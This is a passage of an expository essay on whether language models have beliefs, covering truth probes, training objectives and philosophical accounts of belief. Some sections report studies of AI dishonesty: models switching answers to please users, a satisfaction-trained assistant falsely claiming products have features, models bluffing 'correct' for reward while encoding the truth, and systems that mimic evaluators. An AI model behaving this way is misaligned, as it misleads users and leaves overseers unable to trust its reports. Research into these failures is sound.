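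Poulis and colleagues found that probes' trouble with negated statements depends partly on the layer. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities scored nearly 1 on other plain statements and nearly 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way did well on both. The early activations apparently mix truth with grammatical form, and the model separates them later. This can't fully explain the earlier failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann looked at late layers. They also used an older model and more flexible probes, which may have picked up accidental features more easily.

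Even in later layers, Poulis and colleagues' probes worked mainly for facts that a model can recall. They did much worse on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on such lists reached 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. The probes also did poorly on arithmetic with several steps. These fairly small models may not have finished working out the answer by the full stop, in which case they had not yet formed a judgement for the probe to detect. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so this remains a guess.

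### Searching without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues tried in 2022 to avoid the need for labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It takes many such pairs, runs each sentence through the model, and trains a probe without any information about which sentence is true. If the probe gives the plain statement the number p⁺ and its negation p⁻, training tries to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

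consistency loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as probabilities for a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, which would be useless. To prevent this, the confidence loss adds a penalty of 0.25 when both numbers are 0.5.

In early tests, the method's accuracy was often above 80 percent and slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. This suggested that the method could reveal cases where a model encoded a statement as true but answered that it was false. Accuracy was lower, about 62 percent, on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same general design as today's chatbots.

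A probe can have almost no loss without detecting whether statements are true. For example, a probe that detects only whether a sentence lacks the word "not" might give 0.98 to "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and 0.02 to "Madrid is not the capital of Spain". The consistency loss is (1 − 0.98 − 0.02)² = 0, and the confidence loss is 0.02² = 0.0004. The total is almost zero, so the probe is nearly perfect by the method's standard. But it also gives 0.98 to "Seville is the capital of Spain" and 0.02 to the negation, again with almost no loss. Across many pairs, it would be right about half the time.

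Levinstein and Herrmann found almost exactly this in LLaMA. In layer 56, their probes gave plain statements an average of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, although only about half of each were true. The loss was 0.003, but the accuracy was only 57 percent. The adjustment Burns and colleagues had made to the activations to hide which sentences were negated did not work here. In layer 52, the probes achieved a low loss by using some other feature, and their accuracy was 50 percent.

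A better adjustment might hide the negations, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the basic problem would remain. Any claim and its denial have probabilities that add up to 1, whether the claim is "this statement is true" or "this statement is true and commonly believed". Training a probe only for consistency therefore doesn't determine which of these it finds. The probe's numbers also aren't the model's degrees of belief, because training pushes them toward extremes however unsure the model may be. A pair scored at 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while a pair scored at 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001.

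### Four conditions for a belief-like encoding

Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that no single test is enough. They propose four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. An encoding can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets all four, the more useful it is to regard the encoding as a belief.

*Accuracy* means that the encoding should mostly be right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Beliefs can explain why a model performs well only if most of them are true. Davidson's interpreter makes a similar assumption about speakers of an unknown language, starting with obvious matters such as whether it is raining. But the cases above show that a probe can be accurate on its test data and still detect something other than truth. Accuracy is also hard to check on disputed questions, such as whether people have free will, where a model's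 opinion would be most interesting.

*Coherence* requires the encodings of related statements to fit together. A model that encodes "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as true should encode its negation as false and a rewording such as "Spain's capital is Madrid" as true. It should also handle combinations, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain and Proust was a French author". Researchers can check coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. Coherence alone doesn't show that a model encodes truth, because what is true in Tolkien's novels is also largely coherent, as is much of what most Westerners believe.

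*Uniformity* requires the same encoding across subjects, so that a method developed on cities also works for numbers or people's characters. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is partly for the researcher's convenience, since a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that would be very hard to read. If uniformity were the only requirement, any feature that a model encodes the same way across subjects would qualify, including whether a sentence contains "not".

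*Use* requires the encoding to influence what the model writes in the way a belief would. Many things that influence the output are not beliefs, such as grammatical number. If a researcher changes the encoding of "People" from plural to singular, a model should continue with "is" instead of "are". Use is also harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because the effects of a belief depend on the rest of the system. For example, an honest system and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things.

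All four conditions concern a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how an encoding should persist or change during a conversation, though people expect beliefs to be fairly stable and to change for good reasons.

### How well models meet the conditions

The evidence on uniformity is mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the other four. This seems to support uniformity, but it also means treating "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" much like "Water boils at 100°C at sea level". A direction that groups the two together does not by itself distinguish what is true from what is true in a story, which is the difference between Shanahan's examples of the Moon landing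 and the Shire. People would also call the sentence about Frodo true, but they know to add that it is true in the book.

The same probes failed when a model switched its answer to agree with a user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them on behalf of a user who claimed relevant expertise and favoured a particular answer. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of about 0.55 at distinguishing cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its own. They did about as badly on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues call the switched answers lies, which assumes that the model still held its original view. The model may instead have changed its view because of the user's claimed expertise.

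A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues therefore think that models contain truth directions of varying scope, some of which apply nearly everywhere and others only to one subject. Fine-tuning also seems partly responsible for the failure to detect switched answers. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth reached 0.74 on switched answers in the base model and 0.62 in the chat version.

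They then tested use on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, by steering it while it answered 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions that applied to a single subject raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. These effects are small, and they strengthened answers the model already favoured more than they corrected mistakes. The general direction may have failed partly because of the choice of test, since it mixes in information about deferring to users, which has little to do with a factual quiz. Still, the result is a problem for the four conditions, because a single encoding should meet them all, and here the encoding with the widest scope was not the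 one that helped the model answer correctly.

A model's truth direction can also depend on whether the prompt asks if a statement is correct. Poulis and colleagues compared activations for a bare statement with activations after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost at right angles, so a probe trained on one could fail on the other. Asking the question also made the representation of truth more uniform across subjects. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic carried over only weakly to statements about cities without the question, but reached 0.96 with it. A model that only reads a statement may not assess its truth the way it does when asked.

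In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions together. They trained linear probes on the activations that pass from layer to layer and on single attention heads, the small units within a layer that move information between tokens. The large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions that held across subjects, as Ying and colleagues also found. Coherence was only moderate. Single attention heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which counts a state as a belief if it plays enough of a belief's role.

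This is the best evidence so far that models have belief-like encodings of truth. But the moderate result for coherence is a reason for caution, because the earlier probes failed on coherence. If a model encodes a claim as true in one wording and as doubtful in another, it is unclear which proposition, if any, the model takes to be true.

### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that passing all four tests would be enough. Their main worry is that an encoding could pass them and still be an acceptance rather than a belief. To accept a proposition is to rely on it without necessarily believing it. Accepted propositions also guide what people do, turn up in many subjects and have to fit together to some degree.

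Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by how people behave in different situations. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while acceptances shift with what is at stake. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent throughout a trial but still refuse to lend him her car. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to capture this distinction. It isn't even clear what labelled sentences would train a probe to detect the difference.

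Friedman and Duede also think internal methods are fragile because the researcher chooses which concept to look for. In the Othello experiments, the results depended on whether researchers looked for "black" and "white" or for "mine" and "theirs". Labels for "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" would match most of the labels for "true", but could lead to a different direction. They want researchers to study behaviour across many settings first, and to use internal methods as part of that work.

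Herrmann and Levinstein started from models' internals partly because, when they wrote, most models only answered questions, and their behaviour gave little evidence of what they believed. That reason is weaker now that agents search the web, run code and book hotels. Studying internals and studying behaviour are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Suppose an agent has the same evidence that a hotel is open in two cases, but in one of them a wrong booking would leave a family stranded. If the agent telephones the hotel only in that case, while its encoding of "the hotel is open" stays the same, it resembles the climber who believes that a ladder is stable but checks it anyway. Recognising this requires both observing the call and probing the encoding, because the call alone could also mean that the agent had become less sure.

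### What rewarding correct answers cannot guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., June 2026) proves that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee that a model will report its beliefs honestly. AI researchers call the problem of training a model to do this "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" refers to facts that the people asking cannot observe for themselves.

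Friedl and colleagues count a system's answer as honest if it is the one that the system itself considers most probable. A system might learn to say whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer judging its answers. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, an honest system that understands the code well enough will earn full marks. So will an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the engineer would believe. The two differ only later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot. The honest system reports the flaw, while the simulator calls the code correct.

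The main theorem is that training may produce the simulator when the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, and when the training method does not distinguish between systems that perform equally well in training. A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict. Copying the evaluator then scores better in training than honesty does, so every system capable enough to find the best strategy becomes a simulator.

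These results are narrower than the paper's title suggests. The main theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. It would not apply to a training method that happened to favour honest systems over simulators. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of them, and that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes. They leave feedback based on a system's internals to future work. They also assume that the system has beliefs, which they represent as a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, so the proof is not evidence that language models have beliefs.

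Feedback from a truth probe would draw on more than the model's answers, but it would not necessarily avoid the difficulty. People label the probe's training examples, and "true" and "what the labellers would call true" coincide on every example they label correctly. A probe can therefore learn to detect what the labellers would call true instead of what is true, for much the same reason that a model can.

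### Encoding what other people think

The labellers' opinion is one of many that are useful for a model to track. To continue a story, a model has to track what the characters think as well as what is going on. Suppose Ana leaves her keys in a drawer, and a friend moves them to a shelf while she is out. The story should continue with Ana looking in the drawer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave such stories to two small models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B. It reports that linear probes on the attention heads could read off separately what the main character believed and what was true.

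Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues found in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* that larger models and fine-tuned ones represent other people's beliefs better. But small, irrelevant changes to the prompt disturbed the encoding of a character's belief, while the encoding of the actual facts stayed fairly stable.

Other experiments have begun to show how models keep such perspectives separate. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes a mechanism in which the model stores information at one token together with an address, and places a copy of the address at a later token. When the information is needed, attention matches the copy to the original address and brings the information forward.

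The finding in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* matters more for truth probes. In three models, the same part of the activations carried an object's colour whether the question was about its real colour or the colour a character believed it to be. Swapping this part between the two kinds of question moved the model's answer 87 to 95 percent of the way toward the swapped-in colour. A separate part, the "router", determined whether the model answered about belief or reality.

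Nichols and Stich proposed that people keep pretence in a separate box from belief, even when the content is the same. In these models, the content seems to be stored in one shared place, with nothing there to mark it as fact or as somebody's opinion. A researcher who finds "drawer" encoded in a model's activations therefore still doesn't know whether the model represents the keys as being in the drawer or represents Ana as thinking they are.

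The same uncertainty applies to users and the public. When a user insists that the capital of Spain is Barcelona, a model has reason to encode that the user thinks so, whatever it encodes about Spain's actual capital. Popular mistakes can help separate some of these possibilities. Many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so if a probe gives that statement a low score, it is probably not just detecting popular opinion. It could still be detecting what reference books say.

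## Training toward an objective versus aiming at truth

If a model encodes what reference books say instead of what is true, its training may be the reason. Developers train models to match text, please human raters and pass automated tests, and a false answer can do any of these. Some philosophers conclude that a model's internal states cannot be beliefs, because a belief ought to be true and these states only have to serve the training objective.

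### What each stage of training rewards

In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. The loss for one token is:

loss = −ln P(actual next token | earlier tokens)

Here P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, while a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Training lowers the average loss over all the training text.

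Suppose a lighthouse was finished in 1812, but an old guidebook gave the date as 1790, and eight of the ten web pages about the lighthouse repeat the mistake. The other two take the correct date from parish records. If each date is a single token, a model that gives "1790" a probability of 0.8 and "1812" a probability of 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50 on the date across these pages. A model that gives "1790" a probability of 0.1 and "1812" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 1.86. Pretraining therefore favours the first model, which usually writes the wrong date.

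Fine-tuning on human preferences rewards the answers that raters like. Suppose a lighthouse was built in 1812, but the most likely continuation of a text about it gives the date as 1790. A user mentions that her ancestor built it in 1850, as her family has always said. Raters who can't check the date may prefer a reply that warmly confirms it. If they do, fine-tuning rewards the model for answering 1850.

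A newer method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, replaces the raters with a program that checks each answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the subjects where this works: mathematics, computer code, formal logic, games, and factual questions with answers in a database. With the signs arranged so that higher is better, the objective is:

average of verify(y, y*) − β × D

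Here, y is the model's answer, y* is the reference answer, and "verify" is the checker's score. D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of an earlier version, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. In the lighthouse example, the model is rewarded for answering 1812 if the database's compilers used the parish records, and for answering 1790 if they used the guidebook.

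### Truth as the standard for belief

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that pretraining alone cannot produce beliefs. They grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, but start from the normativist premise that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective however useful it is. A pretrained model's task is to assign the right probabilities to the next token, and its internal states are good or bad only by how well they help with this. They conclude that these states are not beliefs, because the standard for them is fit with the text rather than truth.

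Finding an accurate model of the world inside the network would not show that the network aims at truth. If a simpler, inaccurate model predicted the text better, it would fully serve its purpose, which is prediction. A state that represents the lighthouse as dating from 1790 is false, but it is not an error by the standard of pretraining.

Hattangadi and Schoubye draw a different conclusion from the same facts about training. They argue that if models have any beliefs, these concern statistical correlations between tokens. On this view, a model might have the true belief that "1790" tends to follow certain words without having any belief about the lighthouse.

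The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues more generally that, on some commonly accepted views of belief, large language models cannot have beliefs, given their structure. She sorts views of belief into three groups. Some philosophers deny that belief has any norm. Others, whom she calls mere constitutivists, accept a norm but think it holds only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. Normativists think the norm makes a real demand. She concludes that models cannot have beliefs if either the mere constitutivists or the normativists are right.

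This is the strongest version of Hernandez Flowerman's argument because it assumes so little about the norm that beliefs ought to be true. It applies even if nothing is wrong with a false belief and the norm just spells out what we mean by "belief". A critic who holds that view would still have to explain why a model's states count as beliefs in that sense.

It also doesn't imply that models believe badly. Hanson (2025) argues in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)* that norms of this sort are escapable in a characteristic way, which she calls jurisdictional. A footballer who picks up the ball breaks a rule, but a basketball player who does so doesn't, because the rules of football don't cover basketball. Hofweber and colleagues similarly distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, from a toaster, which is arational because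 standards of rationality don't apply to it.

The argument depends on its premise about belief, which Papineau (2013) rejects in *There Are No Norms of Belief*. He accepts that there are sound prescriptions about what to believe, but thinks they all come from more general values, such as moral or personal ones. On his view, the woman with the plaque ought to get the date right because a wrong one would embarrass her family. If he is right, the lack of a special standard of truth cannot stop a model's states from being beliefs, though they may fail to be beliefs for other reasons.

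### Truth as a means to another end

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a system trained to predict text may still have a use for truth. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make money. Similarly, animals that are usually wrong about the location of food and predators tend to leave fewer descendants, so natural selection can favour accurate beliefs without favouring accuracy for its own sake. A language model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

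Levinstein and Herrmann do not think this has to happen. Theorists have described strategic situations in which evolution favours creatures that misjudge what they stand to gain or lose. Others have worked out when an organism does better by responding in a fixed way than by learning about its surroundings before acting. Training a language model might create strong pressure to track the truth about some subjects and none about others, so Levinstein and Herrmann regard the question of belief as largely empirical.

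A defender of the norm argument can accept the example of the investor. The investor counts as a believer for other reasons, and nobody thinks that her desire for profit sets the standard for her beliefs. The example of evolution is harder to accommodate. Natural selection favoured human brains because they helped people survive and have children. If a state were correct whenever it served what the selecting process ultimately favoured, a belief that a tiger is nearby would be correct whenever it led to more children. That is absurd, and it would mean that people have no beliefs either.

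One reply is that selection can give a part a narrower function than the final goal. A heart helps an animal reproduce by pumping blood, and a heart that pumps badly is defective even in an animal with many offspring. Tracking truth could be the function of beliefs in the same sense. In her doctoral thesis, Schnurr (2017) examines versions of normativism that include teleo-functionalism, which ties the standard of truth to a function of this kind, and intentional teleologism, which ties it to an aim of the believer. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related condition, that a representation must result from a selective process, and think language models appear to meet it.

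But anyone who gives this reply about people has to allow it for networks too. Training selects weights for prediction, and some part of the network could have the narrower function of marking statements as true. Its function could instead be to mark what most pages say, which would predict the ten pages about the lighthouse just as well. The norm argument therefore doesn't prove that a pretrained model has no beliefs, but it does show that anyone who thinks the model has them must find a state that helps it by tracking the truth and not just the text.

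### Which training could supply the standard

Hofweber and colleagues accept that the argument applies to models that have only been pretrained, but they think further training can change the standard. Raters can reward truthful answers, so that training selects internal states for their contribution to truthfulness. Input from a camera could make the states responsive to what is in front of the camera. Developers could also pretrain a model on text, but they would have to choose the text for its truth, because text that merely happened to be true would give the model's states no new purpose.

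If any of these methods works, and the model aims at truth, its beliefs ought to meet a second standard, coherence, because two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true. A model that only has to match the web pages about the lighthouse has no reason to be coherent, since those pages contradict one another.

To extend this to degrees of belief, or credences, Hofweber and colleagues need a way to get a credence from a model that only gives probabilities to tokens. They propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and calculating:

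cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of every way of answering yes, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more", and ds(p) is the total for every way of answering no. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the first group, 0.2 to the second and the rest to evasive replies, its credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The definition covers only beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, and would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

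Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that the lighthouse dates from 1812 and 0.5 that it does not. These credences are incoherent because they add up to more than 1. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by summing the squared distance of each credence from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. The model scores 0.34 if the date is right and 0.74 if it is wrong. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, would score 0.32 and 0.72, so they are more accurate either way. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts are. A system that aims at accuracy should therefore have coherent credences.

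This makes inconsistent answers hard to interpret. A fine-tuned model that contradicts itself may be failing to meet the standard of coherence, or it may be accurately matching contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues report a related experiment that tried to separate these possibilities by training a new model on partly artificial text with a known degree of incoherence. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. They think this largely supports the view that rational norms have an effect, but the same result would also be expected from a model that simply learned its data.

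Their proposal is weakest on human ratings. They acknowledge that feedback may connect a model only to what raters think is true, yet they conclude that models trained this way count as fine-tuned for truthfulness. Whether that is right depends on what the raters reward. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a case where training rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. An assistant helped shoppers who wanted a product with a particular feature. It was privately told that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or neither. The table shows how often the model Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

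| What the assistant's information showed | Before training on user satisfaction | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions and treated the probabilities of its answers as its internal beliefs. They conclude that the training made the model indifferent to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about the products. They distinguish this indifference from lying, because a liar tends to say the opposite of what they believe, so the liar's claims still depend closely on their beliefs. A multiple-choice answer is itself an output, so treating it as an internal belief is a strong assumption. Still, training on human approval clearly moved this model's claims away from the truth. Most developers try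 to reward accuracy as well as satisfaction, so the effect may not be this large in every assistant.

### Answers that a program can check

Verifiable rewards seem like a better route to truth because they don't depend on a rater's opinion. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, this training can go wrong only if a model finds answers that pass the check without being correct. This can happen with code, because tests may miss a bug, but not with a sound proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs.

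In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) examined when training teaches a model to exploit this gap. Their models had to judge whether a short program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program failed, and a checker could confirm the failure. It could also answer "correct", which was rewarded without any check, so calling a buggy program "correct" was a bluff that always earned a reward.

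The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem (eight, in this study) and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Let b be the payment for saying "correct", r the payment for a confirmed bug, and p the model's initial rate of success at demonstrating bugs when it tries. A bluff earns b, and an honest attempt earns pr on average, so honesty should survive when:

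pr / b > 1

One model had a success rate of 0.735, so if the reward for both answers is 1, an honest attempt averages only 0.735 and training favours the bluff. If the reward for a confirmed bug is 2, an honest attempt averages 1.47. The full condition is stricter at first, because training on correct programs also pushes the model toward saying "correct". Models just above the threshold therefore bluffed more before recovering. Across seven sets of experiments, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run above the threshold.

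The checker helped models regain honesty in the logic puzzles, where a model had to say whether a conclusion followed from certain facts and rules. Bottman and Oblomkov compared it with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at a rate equal to the model's initial success rate, so the expected reward was the same at the start. Just below the threshold, at 0.95, all four runs with the checker lost honesty and then regained it, whereas all four with the lottery collapsed. The checker runs ended with honest verdicts on 68 to 85 percent of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. Because the checker rewarded only valid demonstrations, the models got better at producing them until honesty earned more reward than bluffing.

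Increasing the reward for honest verdicts did not always make the models more accurate. At a ratio of 3, the two code models had learned to say "buggy" too often, and they labeled only 45 and 52 percent of the correct programs as correct.

The most important result about belief came from a linear probe that the researchers trained before reinforcement learning began. On the simpler logic puzzles, the probe could still recover the right answer from the activations of models whose honesty had fallen sharply. The reward had changed which verdict the models wrote without erasing the information about which one was true. The models were small, and the general doubts about truth probes apply here too, but the result fits what Liang and colleagues found in their shopping assistant by a different method.

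Other researchers have tried to make the reward better reflect whether answers are true. *TruthRL* (2025) accounts for a model's uncertainty in its reward, and training with it reduced false answers in models of several sizes. The quality of the checker mattered a great deal, since with a less discerning one, both false and meaningful answers became extremely rare. *KnowRL* (2025) aims to reduce the high rate of invented facts in models that reason at length before answering. It splits the reasoning into single factual claims and checks each against a knowledge base, so a model can't earn full reward for a right answer reached through false steps.

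Verifiable rewards do tie training to truth for some subjects. When a model learns to prove theorems with a sound checker, the reward cannot favour a false theorem over a true one, and a state that helps the model by tracking validity has a function that involves truth. This is the best case for the view that training can supply the standard that belief requires. But success with theorems doesn't give the model's states about lighthouses such a function. For facts of that kind, the checker has to consult a database or a knowledge base, so the model is again trained to match what somebody wrote down.

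### Being optimized and having an aim

Even with a perfect checker, training a model toward truth would not guarantee that the model aims at truth. In training, an algorithm outside the network changes the weights, and the loss can fall without the network representing the loss or trying to lower it. A system has an aim when it detects that its own states fall short of some standard and changes them for that reason. Evolution optimized people for reproduction, but many of them use contraception, which shows how much a system's aims can differ from what it was optimized for.

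Hofweber and colleagues apply this distinction to changes of belief. They regard retraining a model or editing its weights, so that it gives a new date for the lighthouse, as an external modification rather than a rational response by the model. They also thought in 2024 that norms for revising beliefs did not yet apply to language models, because it was unclear what would count as a model's evidence. Their view is less convincing for an agent that looks up the parish records and corrects its draft of the plaque, since its weights have not changed.

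Conforming to a standard is also different from being committed to it, as *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* points out. A railway timetable may be accurate in every line without aiming at anything. A careful historian may misdate a lighthouse because she trusted a guidebook, but she is committed to accuracy and will correct the date when she sees the records. The paper argues that such a commitment requires a capacity for reflection, a requirement that would apply to people, animals and machines.

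An agent that checks its work shows more sign of having an aim than a model that answers at once, and an agent that chooses actions by their expected value shows more still. But an agent that checks its work may be aiming to pass the check rather than to find the truth. To tell which, researchers need cases where the two aims would lead to different actions. Suppose a coding agent has passed every test and then notices a bug that the tests miss. If it fixes the bug even though this cannot improve its score, the aim of passing the tests does not explain the fix. One such fix would be weak evidence that the agent aims at truth, since its training may have rewarded thoroughness in general.

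Low loss doesn't show what a model holds to be true either. It is an average over a huge amount of text, and two models with the same average could treat different dates as correct, or treat none as correct. Even a correct answer may show little about how the model reached it. The Alignment Forum post *How do LLMs give truthful answers* suggests, speculatively, that a model answering immediately usually gives the answer it does because sources such as Wikipedia gave it and training gave those sources extra weight, rather than because the model assessed the evidence. High reward is no more informative, since the bluffing models received it for verdicts that their own activations contradicted.

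A language model can even perform better when its reasoning is less coherent. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* compared several ways for language models to take in new evidence. Some came close to Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising credences, while others relied on learned shortcuts, which often led to better results on the task. The researchers infer that the models' probabilities are inaccurate, so reasoning from them correctly can make the results worse.

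Researchers have to compare a model's answers to find out which propositions it holds. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) attributes a belief to a model only if its answers to several related questions agree, and larger models passed this check more often. A model that wrongly dated the lighthouse to 1790 under every wording would also pass. It should, because beliefs can be false, as when a person learns a wrong date from a guidebook.

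## Weak definitions of belief and how well they predict behaviour

The MASK test compares a model's answers with one another, without examining its training or activations. Several philosophers think that whether a system has beliefs, or at least something that serves many of the same functions, depends only on its behaviour. A system can meet their definitions without being conscious, storing any particular inner representation or vouching for anything.

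### What the weak definitions require

Daniel Dennett credits a system with beliefs when treating it as rational makes sense of its behaviour. In what he called the intentional stance, an observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its information, abilities and purposes, and predicts that it will act accordingly. His simplest example was a thermostat. An observer who supposes that it believes the room is too cold and wants the room to be warmer will correctly predict that it will switch on the heating. Anyone who knows how thermostats work can predict this too, so mentioning beliefs adds very little. But Dennett saw no sharp line between a thermostat and a person, though a person's beliefs help to predict a huge variety of actions rather than only one or two.

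Some AI researchers use the stance in practice. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, write that knowing any two of beliefs, desires and actions often helps to predict the third. In their example, a programmer notices that Google's model Gemini "thinks" a project uses one tool for managing software packages when it uses another, so the programmer names the right tool in the prompt and tries again. Describing the error as something the model thinks is easy and leads to the right correction.

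Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman gave interpretationism a strict form in 2025. In their definition, quoted by Smolin and Wilder (2026) in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. The definition requires nothing else, and it does not say how good the predictions must be. It also assigns beliefs and desires together. Someone who picks up an umbrella may believe that it is raining and want to stay dry, or believe that the sun is strong and want shade. One action isn't enough to tell which pair the person has, but a long series of actions usually is.

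Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that interpretationism gives a reason to think that models have beliefs. A model can invent a new name for part of a diagram. The easiest explanation is that it intends the name to apply to that part, and this kind of explanation also predicts how a model would answer further questions that use a name it invented. This can count as evidence even for readers who are unsure of interpretationism. Suppose Ana gives interpretationism a 30 percent chance of being right. If it is right, the naming example raises the probability that models have beliefs from 0.5 to 0.9, and if it is wrong, the probability stays at 0.2. Her overall probability then rises from 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29 to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

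David Chalmers defines a system as having quasi-beliefs if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as a believer's. Interpretationists say that meeting this condition is what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term, so people who reject interpretationism can use the term too. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that the models people talk to have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they have any mental states. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his warning that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment occupies a certain space and quasi-desires to travel across it.

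Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief demands more than these, because it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, expects that researchers will disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. Meanwhile, people will still want to discuss what a nursing robot "knows" about where the pills are. For this purpose he defines belief*, written with an asterisk, which drops the requirement of consciousness. A language model believes* a proposition if it meets roughly these conditions:

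- It consistently gives the proposition as its answer when someone asks directly.
- It frequently writes things that fit the proposition when the proposition bears on another topic.
- It rarely denies the proposition or its obvious consequences, and rarely claims not to know.
- It commonly draws the conclusions that plainly follow from the proposition and its other beliefs*, when those conclusions matter to what it is writing.
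- These tendencies stay fairly stable unless the model receives evidence against the proposition.

Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves the conditions imprecise, because the conditions for having a character trait or a human belief are imprecise too. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, listed the elements in order, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought models of the time probably had no belief* about this, though their answers about the capital of France were stable enough to count as a belief*. Newer models make far fewer such mistakes, but the example still shows how a system can believe* some things while only producing sentences about others.

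### Do they admit too much?

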